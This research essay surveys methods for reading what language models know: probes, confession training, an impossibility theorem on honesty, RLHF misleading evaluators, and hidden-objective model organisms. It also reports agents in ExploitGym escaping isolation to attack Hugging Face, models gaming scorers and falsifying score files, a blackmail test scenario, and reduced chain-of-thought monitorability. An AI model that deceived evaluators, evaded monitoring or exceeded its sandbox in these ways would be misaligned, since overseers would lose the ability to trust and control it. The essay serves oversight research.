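Parameter count is a poor guide to how much a probe has to read. In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V4, each layer contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token, so the model uses only a small share of its parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V4 has about 59 times as many parameters as the largest model in Kumar's study, but the list of activations that represents a token is only a third longer, so a linear probe would need only a third more weights.

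The same design could make circuits much harder to trace. If a layer had 100 experts and used five for each token, the router could choose among about 75 million combinations. A complete account would have to explain why the router chose those five as well as what they did. But the router's choices are easy to record and might provide clues, for example if one expert handled mostly computer code.

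Long reasoning adds activations without adding parameters. A model like DeepSeek-V4 computes about 437,000 layer activations per token, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning would produce nearly 9 billion. A probe that gave a false alarm on one token in 1,000 would give about 20 over that many tokens, so even a good probe would need a much stricter cutoff.

The methods described above used much shorter texts. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary on passages of 64 tokens, and acknowledged that this might be too short to capture the model's most interesting behaviour. Villuri and colleagues also found that extended reasoning could produce better answers than the pre-reasoning logit margin allowed. The model probably computed something new as it reasoned, which no probe could have read from its activations at the start.

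Tools let a system keep information outside its network. An AI agent might look up a password, save it in a file and open the file an hour later. In the meantime, its activations need not represent the password. Investigators would have to read the file as well as the activations, which is easy if they know the file exists.

A model could also reason without words, by feeding activations from its last layer back into its first instead of choosing a token. A probe could still read those activations if researchers had labelled examples of what to look for. Tracing the circuit would be harder, because twenty passes through a 61-layer network would amount to 1,220 layers of calculation, with no words in between from which researchers could infer what each pass did.

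### Using AI systems to label and trace

If human labour is the main obstacle, AI systems might be able to do much of the work. Templeton and colleagues already used Claude 3 Opus to help interpret another model. They gave it a proposed label for a feature and pieces of text that activated the feature, and asked it to rate the match from 0, for irrelevant text, to 3, for text that the feature cleanly identified. Lieberum and colleagues also hoped automation would speed up circuit tracing.

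Newer systems do more than rate labels. For example, Anthropic's AI agents used written descriptions of a misaligned model's activations to investigate it. But such descriptions can contain made-up details, as the activation oracles' did, and feature labels can also be wrong.

A common mistake is to label a feature too broadly. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". Suppose the feature is active 50 times in a text that contains "stop" 1,000 times. The label "stop" has a recall of 100%, because it covers every case where the feature is active. But its precision is only 5%, because the feature is active in only 50 of the 1,000 cases the label covers.

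This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because their features become more specific. It also takes a lot of work to detect. A checker can measure recall using only text that activates the feature, but measuring precision also requires searching for text that fits the label without activating the feature.

A label can fit all the available examples and still be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. An AI system shown only the photographs that most strongly activated a feature might label it "fish" when the feature detected fingers. Testing the label on pictures of fish without hands and hands without fish can catch this mistake.

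Gao and colleagues tried a broader check on GPT-2, a small early language model. They used a program to describe when each feature was active in terms of short patterns of words. They then replaced the real feature activations with the values the descriptions predicted and let the model continue. Poor descriptions would make the model's predictions worse. Larger dictionaries with fewer active features did better on this test, and the descriptions explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent words could. A similar test could measure how much of a larger model an AI system's labels explain, without anyone reading them all.

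Measures of overall performance could still miss a few dangerous mistakes, and so could spot checks by people. If someone checks 300 random labels and finds no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. In a dictionary with 12 million working features, that could still mean nearly 120,000 wrong labels. If only 50 of the features related to deceiving people, a random sample of 300 would include one of them about once in 800 attempts. To test those features more closely, people would first have to find them using the automated labels.

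## Whether questioning a model or reading its written reasoning is enough

Unlike using a probe, asking a model a question requires no labelled examples or access to activations. If a model's answers or written reasoning revealed its internal knowledge, researchers would have much less need to read its activations.

### Asking the model and training it to confess

Anyone who can send a model a message can question it, even if its weights are secret, as with many commercial models. Questioning also compares well with some alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues learned far more about the fictional people in their study by asking the models directly than by using activation oracles. On the logic problems from Villuri and colleagues, the model's output scores already contained most of what a probe could recover.

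Developers can also train models to answer more honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answered a user, the researchers sent it another message asking for a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about.

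A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheats and then admits it therefore keeps any reward it earned by cheating and gets another reward for admitting it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, as if it had checked, but the counts were wrong. The third sentence ended in "(12)" but had 20 words. The model wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

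In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without admitting it an average of 4.4% of the time. This seems to be a share of all answers, so the share of failures that went unreported must be higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half the tests, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth. OpenAI found that in almost all the unreported cases, the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

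Another experiment used a weak, easily exploited model to score both the answers and the confessions. The main model learned to write answers that the weak model scored higher but a stronger judge rated less accurate. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end of training they reported nearly every failure.

The judges didn't need to know in advance whether the model had followed its instructions. OpenAI thinks the method works because a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to write than a false one that holds together. This is plausible when the judge can check the evidence directly, for example by counting the words in a letter. It is less clear what would happen in the SmartVault, where the judge sees the same false footage as the owner. That footage would support a report that the diamond is safe, whether or not the report was true.

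### The weather reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether training on a system's answers can ever guarantee honesty. Its main example is an AI weather reporter that receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about them. The developers see the same reports, so if they ask for the temperature, they can check the answer against the report and score it 1 or 0.

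Sunshine affects the temperature and the rainfall, so the system may be able to infer whether the sun was shining, perhaps better than the developers can. But nobody measures sunshine, so the developers' score cannot depend directly on whether the sun was actually shining.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability, even if that value is false. In another of their examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the referee repeats one of their mistakes, the decision is honest but wrong.

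If developers could always check whether an answer was true, they could encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, because a system's best guess is the answer most likely to earn the reward. The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, the best guesses of a capable enough system with enough information are always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

The developers can only score an answer about sunshine against their own best guess. This allows a second kind of system, which the researchers call an evaluation simulator. It is a more general version of the human simulator, since the evaluator could be another AI system.

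Suppose that every warm, dry day in the training data was sunny, and that the developers always judge such days to be sunny. An honest system, which reports its own estimate of the weather, and an evaluation simulator, which predicts the developers' judgement, both answer "sunny" on these days and get full marks. Later, people use the system in a region where smoke from forest fires often hides the sun on warm, dry days. If the system can recognise smoky days from small changes in the measurements that the developers overlook, the honest system answers "not sunny" on those days, while the simulator still answers "sunny".

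The answer developers expect can also differ from an honest system's answer when the question is about something they measure. If the wind gauge jams and always shows zero, developers who trust the reading will expect the answer "no wind", but an honest system that knows about the fault will infer the wind from the other measurements.

### Why the two systems earn the same reward

The proof compares two ways of scoring an answer:

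honesty score = 1 if the answer is B, otherwise 0

approval score = 1 if the answer is E, otherwise 0

B is the system's best guess about the truth, and E is what the evaluator judges to be true. If the evaluator is right throughout training, and the system can tell what is true, E equals B in every training case. Any answer then gets the same score whether it is compared with B or with E, so no amount of this training data can distinguish a system that tries to match B from one that tries to match E. If E differs from B in some situation outside the training data, the second system will answer dishonestly there.

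Friedl and colleagues conclude that training may produce the evaluation simulator even if every training score is correct. So no training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee that the system will be honest.

A related theorem shows that if evaluators make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that gets the highest possible score is dishonest, because it has to repeat those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues had made the same point informally about systematic errors in labels.

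The theorems rely on several simplifications:

- The system and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch.
- The system never misreads its observations.
- It performs as well as possible in every situation covered by the training data.
- The training strategy is "indifferent", meaning that for all the developers know, it might produce any of the systems that perform equally well in training.

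The first three make the problem easier or the system more capable than it would be in practice. The result depends mostly on the last. Real training algorithms favor some of the systems that fit the data over others, because some are easier to learn. If honest answering is usually the easier of the two, training might produce honest systems nearly every time. The theorem would still apply as long as the developers had no proof of this, because indifference depends on what they know.

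The theorem assigns no probability to either outcome, so it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, much as the proof about contrast-consistent search did not show which property a probe would find. It also doesn't show that reading activations would succeed. A probe trained on the developers' judgements about sunshine could track those judgements instead of the sunshine, for the same reason.

Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could use interpretability methods to provide feedback during training. The score would then depend on more than the system's answers, so the theorem would not apply in the same way. But developers would be training the system against the method they use to read it, which is the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

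Confession training is also based on behaviour, because the judge scores what the model writes. The theorem allows such training to succeed, but the result about predictable mistakes suggests that a model with the highest possible score should have learned to fool a weak judge in its confessions as well as in its answers. In the weak-judge experiment, OpenAI's model did not learn to do this in its confessions, perhaps because admitting a failure was already an easy way to score well. More training could change that. The experiments used relatively little computing power and data, and OpenAI left open whether the honesty would hold at a larger scale.

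### Training on human approval

The theorem does not establish how often ordinary training teaches a model to satisfy its evaluators rather than to be right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In this method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training adjusts the first model to earn high predicted ratings.

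In one task, the model, based on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained one version on people's general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and another on people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question.

In the second task, a different 7-billion-parameter model wrote short programs. There were too few human ratings for this task, so the researchers used an automatic substitute. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgements.

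They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program. For each task, these evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read carefully in three minutes.

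| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's outputs were hardly more often correct, but the evaluators approved more of them, including many more of the wrong ones. They misjudged 58.5% of the outputs from the version trained on judgements of arguments, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

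The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on passages both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. The trained model often supported wrong answers with invented statistics or quotations that sounded more convincing than those the earlier model invented. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the dataset's full set of tests, while a faulty program from the earlier model passed 58% but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

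When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct outputs instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less, so the problem was mainly what the reward measured. Nobody had asked these models to deceive anyone, so the experiment is more relevant to ordinary development than most studies of models deliberately trained to mislead.

The results don't show that the models knew the right answers. A model can learn to defend a wrong answer well without being able to tell that it is wrong. The models were also small and are now old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

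The researchers also tried a probe that had detected a deliberately corrupted model's faulty programs with an AUC of 0.993, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own model. This suggests that probes should not be tested only on artificial deception. However, the original version of the probe learned from only two examples, both about whether the model was a helpful AI. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what a probe trained on correct and faulty programs could find.

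### What written reasoning can reveal

People can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. They don't have to ask for this reasoning, and it can be especially informative when a problem is too hard for the model to solve in one step.

A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more steps than those layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and reuse them. For example, to follow an ant through thirty moves on a grid, a longer version of the maze task from Villuri and colleagues, the model can write the ant's position after each move and work out the next position from that. Writing false positions would usually make the final one wrong, so the need to solve the problem keeps the written steps fairly accurate.

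There is no such pressure when the model can find the answer without writing anything. It may retrieve the fact that Paris is the capital of France before it writes any reasoning, and its written explanation can then say anything. A chain of thought is faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer, but a reward for correct answers doesn't require this. For instance, when models recovered from errors that Goel and colleagues inserted into the written reasoning, the final answer could not have come from the written steps alone.

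A chain of thought can also leave things out. A model might write accurate calculations without mentioning why it chose that approach, or what it predicts its evaluators will prefer. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, they recreate the problem in the theorem, because the model can learn to write what its evaluators like to read. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

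### Inferring motives from a thousand transcripts

The most extensive public example of using models' written reasoning to explain their behaviour comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software using a specific flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face together.

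METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to explain why. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

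METR concluded that the agents were mostly looking for information about the scoring program, although the attack alone might suggest that they wanted to steal solutions to their tasks. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret piece of data as proof that it had broken in. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, but the agents had worked out how to generate the data without breaking in. OpenAI didn't check how agents obtained the data, so they could have submitted it and received full marks. They didn't submit it because they believed that the scorer would check.

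This is close to the goal of ELK, since the reasoning revealed a false belief that explained the agents' actions. Their actions alone would have been much harder to interpret. The reasoning also showed that agents knew the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway, partly because they thought the findings would help the group.

The messages make this account more convincing, because agents relied on them to divide up the work. For example, one agent that coordinated many others asked them to look for a link between Hugging Face's servers and the software they had to break into, though it wrote that such a link was unlikely. The others found none, and the agent then seemed to abandon the attack, as one would expect from its stated aim. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have just stopped running.

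METR also noticed that the agents worried about a scorer reading the record of their actions but didn't seem to worry about it reading their reasoning. METR wasn't sure why, but raises the possibility that because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, the models had little reason to expect their reasoning to affect their score. If so, the reasoning was informative partly because developers had not rewarded or punished it.

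Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent description, and the summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive.

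GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no sign that it had lied in its analysis but could not rule this out. The investigators spot-checked what they could, so the broad account is probably sound, but some of the smaller stories deserve more caution.

### A newer model that reveals less in its reasoning

A week after METR published its report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people learn less about its behaviour from its chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to OpenAI's more detailed safety document, quoted by The Stack, monitorability was significantly lower for outputs of most lengths.

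Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The two findings are compatible because a model can misbehave less often and still leave fewer signs in its reasoning when it does.

The change mainly affects what people can conclude when they find nothing wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 task out of 100 and never reports misbehaviour that didn't happen. If its reasoning reveals 90% of the real cases, the chance of misbehaviour after a clean chain of thought is about 0.1%. If its reasoning reveals only half of them, the chance is about 0.5%. An admission would be equally informative in both cases, but less common in the second.

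Changes in how developers build models could make written reasoning even less useful. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers more than once before the model writes a token, so more of the calculation happens without words. The safety experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until models did all their reasoning without writing any of it down. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

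Questioning would still be possible if models stopped reasoning in words. OpenAI found that confessions worked even for answers the model gave without any chain of thought. The company also says the Astra results show why it is important to develop ways to audit a model beyond examining its chain of thought.

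## What elicitation methods have found in deployed models and in models built for testing

Methods that look beyond a model's answers and written reasoning are worth using only if they find something the answers and reasoning leave out. The clearest tests use model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a specific flaw or secret. The researchers know what is hidden, so they can tell whether a method found it. Results from deployed models are more informative about present risks, but researchers usually have no known answer to check them against.

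A method recovers withheld knowledge if it produces a fact that the model has but a reader couldn't infer from its text. Classifying texts as honest or dishonest is easier, because the text often contains clues to the answer and whoever builds the classifier already knows what to look for.

### Models that use a fact and deny knowing it

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret. The Taboo models, which researchers later used to test activation oracles, learned from 300 conversations to hint at a secret word that never appeared in the training data. A second model learned to follow encoded instructions, such as one to reply in Polish, without revealing their meaning. The third kind gave health and lifestyle advice suited to a woman, or in other versions to a man, but claimed not to know the user's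 gender.

The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they asked a Taboo model to choose any word and give hints about it, and it usually chose the secret word. On tests like this, the models did about as well as ordinary models that had been given the secret.

A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret from a single conversation and whatever information the method provided. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and when the secret was a gender, it had only two options to choose from.

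Some of the methods used only text, for instance by having the model continue a passage that someone else had begun. Others used the model's activations. The logit lens, for example, converts activations from a middle layer into scores for possible next words, using the step the model normally applies to its last layer. Cywiński and colleagues also gave the auditor features from sparse autoencoders.

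In ordinary conversations, information from the activations made the auditor much more successful in most settings. The same kind of information from the original model, before it had learned a secret, didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instructions.

The results were different when the conversation was a direct attempt to get the secret. The best outside methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for both gender and the encoded instructions. Methods that used activations did better than the conversation alone but worse than the best outside methods. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo models.

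Cywiński and colleagues think the internal methods did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. A Taboo model can say "I can't tell you" without representing the word "gold", so a reading of its activations would miss the word even though it is still stored in the weights. An investigator therefore has to give the model a task that requires the secret, such as writing a hint, before reading its activations. In the SmartVault, predicting the later footage is already such a task.

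According to a footnote in the study, the Taboo and gender models in its first draft were trained on little besides their secrets, and their activations were biased towards those secrets. This made the internal methods look unrealistically good on the Taboo models. The researchers retrained both kinds of model with ten times as many unrelated conversations as secret-related ones, and the results above come from the retrained models.

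### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams of people to find out what was wrong with it. The model had learned that the reward models used in its training, which predict how people will rate an answer, had a fixed set of biases, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model catered to these biases and hid that it was doing so. The researchers had invented the biases, so an outsider couldn't recognise them from general knowledge.

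Some auditors could examine the model's internals, while others could only exchange text with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

This is good evidence that people can uncover a concealed objective, but weaker evidence for any one method, since a team can combine several tools with its own guesses. A team also can't repeat the search once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game in which access to text alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately do badly on tests.

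### A second persona that reviews the answer

*Split Personality Training* tried a different approach on a public copy of the hidden-objective model, based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The researchers added a small set of weights that they could switch on and off. The model first answers a user with these weights off, so they can't affect the answer. The researchers then switch them on and ask the model to review its answer. The review ends in a verdict of "pass" or "fail", and the user never sees it.

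The training reviews had to contain information that someone reading only the answer couldn't know. Otherwise, the persona might have learned to imitate an outside reader, much as a human simulator does. The researchers had a model do each task under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training reviews and could see which instructions had produced each answer. None of the training examples contained the invented biases.

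The table shows how well different reviewers judged the hidden-objective model's answers, half of which catered to a bias.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden-objective model itself | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Second persona, processing the conversation again | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Second persona, using the original activations | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

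The second row is the most useful comparison. An ordinary Llama model with no information about the biases still flagged almost half of the biased answers, so the text must have contained some clues. The persona did much better, though part of its lead could come from its training as a reviewer, which the ordinary model didn't have.

The persona's written answers are stronger evidence than its scores. It explained, for example, that it had mentioned a country's population because its reward model favoured such details. When the researchers switched it on in an empty conversation and asked it to describe itself, it often listed several of the biases. It couldn't have found these facts in the text, so it was revealing knowledge the model had withheld.

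It is less clear that the persona did this by reading the model's activations. In the better version, the extra weights are on while the network reprocesses the whole conversation, so it computes new activations. The version that reused the activations that produced the original answer was 11 points less accurate. The method is therefore more like questioning a slightly altered copy of the model than using a probe.

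The persona was right 90.6% of the time on kinds of misbehaviour it hadn't trained on, compared with 81.0% for linear probes on a different model. It did very badly on invented statistics unless it had trained on them. The researchers suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false, in which case there would be no hidden knowledge to report. The persona also sometimes described a bias accurately but still passed the answer, arguing that the behaviour was legitimate.

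### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

An elicitation method may work on one model organism only because of how that model was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 model organisms, using four training recipes for each of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, like constant flattery, while others appear only in certain situations, like a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

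Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. Many of them then revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method trained the model to imitate answers that did not reveal it, and a harsher method also penalised the model for answers that did.

The investigator was an AI agent, running Claude Haiku 4.5, that could talk to the model being tested and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous because a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten to believe.

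With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It worked from outside, with a helper model writing many varied passages for the target to continue. Tools that used the target's internals helped only with some training recipes:

| The model learned its behaviour from | Training against confession | Average effect of an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
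| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points |

One poor tool lowers these averages. It changed the target's activations in a direction meant to make it more honest, but the target often claimed faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. In the first row, this tool lowered the success rate from 40% to about 29%. The other four internal tools must then have averaged about 51%, a gain of 11 points.

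An internal tool can also find good evidence that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. In another case, where the target criticised proposed laws on AI, features about regulation raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the outside tools raised it to 15.

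So Sheshadri and colleagues measured a tool together with a fairly small agent, and a better investigator might learn more from the same readings. But even in the first row, the best outside tool succeeded 87% of the time. An auditor who can use only one method on these models should probably generate many varied prompts.

### What deception probes catch and miss

A lie detector can be useful for ELK even if it can't determine the truth itself. If the SmartVault's reporter outputs "the diamond is there" and a reliable detector classifies that statement as a lie, the owner can conclude that the diamond is gone.

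*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known attempt to detect deception with probes, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research in 2025. They trained several kinds of probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on unfamiliar situations, including one where the model hides insider trading and one where it deliberately does badly on a safety test. Logistic regression was best at telling deceptive replies from texts unrelated to deception, but that comparison is easy because topic alone could separate the two groups. The kinds of probe differed less at telling deceptive replies from honest ones, which is closer to what a model's owner needs.

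Liars' Bench, published later that year, collected several kinds of lie and showed that probes which work on one kind often fail on another. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested seven types of probe on four of the original benchmark's datasets, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives the AUC of a logistic regression probe at two depths in the network. The last column shows how well a probe could do when trained on labelled examples of the same kind of lie.

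| The lie | AUC a fifth of the way through | AUC two-thirds of the way through | Trained on the same lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer about a hazardous subject | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

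The probe did fairly well on lies the model was instructed to tell, but little better than guessing on the gender secret. Cywiński and colleagues easily recovered the same kind of secret with outside methods, though from different models.

On the last kind of lie, the probe usually scored honest replies as more suspicious than lies. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of about 0.87, but a user would need labeled examples of this kind of lie to know to reverse them. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that, inside the network, false denials of hazardous knowledge look like the opposite of simple made-up claims. The probe may instead have been responding to something else, such as the cautious tone of a refusal.

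The high scores in the last column show that something in the activations separates lies from honest replies in each dataset. It could be knowledge the model withholds, or just a difference in how the replies are written. A detector that uses only the text would help distinguish the two.

More flexible probes and features from sparse autoencoders brought no consistent improvement. Neither did a design from Apollo, which asks the model whether its last response was deceptive, inserts the answer "No", and reads the activations at that answer. According to Moustafa and colleagues, this design distinguished deceptive replies from control texts almost perfectly in Apollo's tests, but its AUC averaged 0.41 in their own.

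They also report how many lies each probe caught at a cutoff of 0.5, but not how many honest replies it flagged. One probe caught 96% of the wrong answers about hazardous subjects, but its AUC was only 0.64, so it probably flagged most of the honest answers too.

Models may represent deception along many directions rather than one. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe to detect deception, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process with new probes. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter model. If different kinds of lies involve different directions, a probe trained on one kind could easily miss the others.

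*AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes for deception by AI agents that use tools, and reports detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates. For falsified results, the probe's AUC was 0.979. But with the cutoff set so that 2% of neutral turns caused a false alarm, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

False alarms add up over an agent's turns, as they do over the tokens of a long chain of thought. If an honest agent takes 20 turns, each with an independent 2% chance of setting off the alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

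The agents in this test ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as GLM processed a copy of the record. GLM hadn't falsified anything and had no access to Gemini's activations. So the probe was classifying a text, and its success is not evidence of what Gemini knew.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Sparse autoencoder features failed to detect strategic lies in a game but showed clear patterns in replies about insider trading. The researchers had sorted those replies by whether the model made the trade, only found it, or refused, which anyone could tell by reading them.

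Researchers can also look for lies without access to activations. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) asked a model a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, then gave the answers to a simple classifier. The classifier was trained only on answers from GPT-3.5 when told to lie about facts, but it also worked on other models and on flattering lies. These models are old, but a new probe should still have to outperform a method this simple.

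### Words that a model is disposed to say

Most of the probes above were tested on open models. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method called the Jacobian lens, which it had also used on its own commercial models (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Like the logit lens, it turns activations from a middle layer into a ranked list of words. The logit lens assumes that the middle layers use the same format as the last one, while the Jacobian lens estimates how to convert between them.

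To do this, the researchers measure how a small change in one layer's activations changes the final layer's activations, both at the current token and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand ordinary prompts. This gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. If h is a list of activations and W is the model's own table for turning final activations into scores for words, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

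scores = W J h

Suppose a layer has two activations. On average, raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the score for "fake" and 0.5 to the score for "recipe", while raising the second by 1 subtracts 1 from "fake" and adds 1 to "recipe". For activations of 3 and 1, "fake" scores 6 − 1 = 5 and "recipe" scores 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, so "fake" ranks first. The score means only that activations like these tend to make the word more likely, now or later, so the model may not be about to write it.

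Changing the activations shows that models use some of what the lens finds. When the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the word "spider" appears in the lens's output, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues then tried the lens on the model that secretly catered to biases. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens didn't reveal either one. The two words are a clue to something the model concealed, but they reveal much less than the second persona did. Most of the other words were ordinary ones like "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor who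 didn't know about the objective would have to notice the two that mattered and guess what they meant.

The researchers also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, its lists contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which the researchers interpret as signs of deceptive intent. But these words were already common when the model had only read documents about cheating and had not yet practised it, so they may partly reflect the subject of those documents. Practice on coding tasks then made the words more common, and they never appeared on requests unrelated to code, which fits the researchers' interpretation better.

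### Readings from Claude before and after release

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes what the lens found in models not trained to keep secrets. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive, but before it wrote anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as staged.

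When the researchers then suppressed the directions for these and similar words and reran the test, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on information it hadn't mentioned. I find this the most convincing example from a deployed model, because the researchers knew the scenario was staged and tested whether the information mattered. Suppressing those directions could have had other effects on the model, so it is uncertain how much of the change came from losing the suspicion.

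The second example comes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the file of scores instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values and "realistic" as it decided on the edit. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible. The edit was visible in the record of the model's actions, so an auditor could have caught it without the lens, but the lens added evidence that it was intentional.

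The lens can also show how a model evaluates the text it is reading. When search results contained hidden text meant to manipulate the model, the lens showed the words "injection" and "fake". This is close to classifying the text, since a careful reader could also spot the manipulation, but it would still be useful to know that a model had detected it and carried on anyway.

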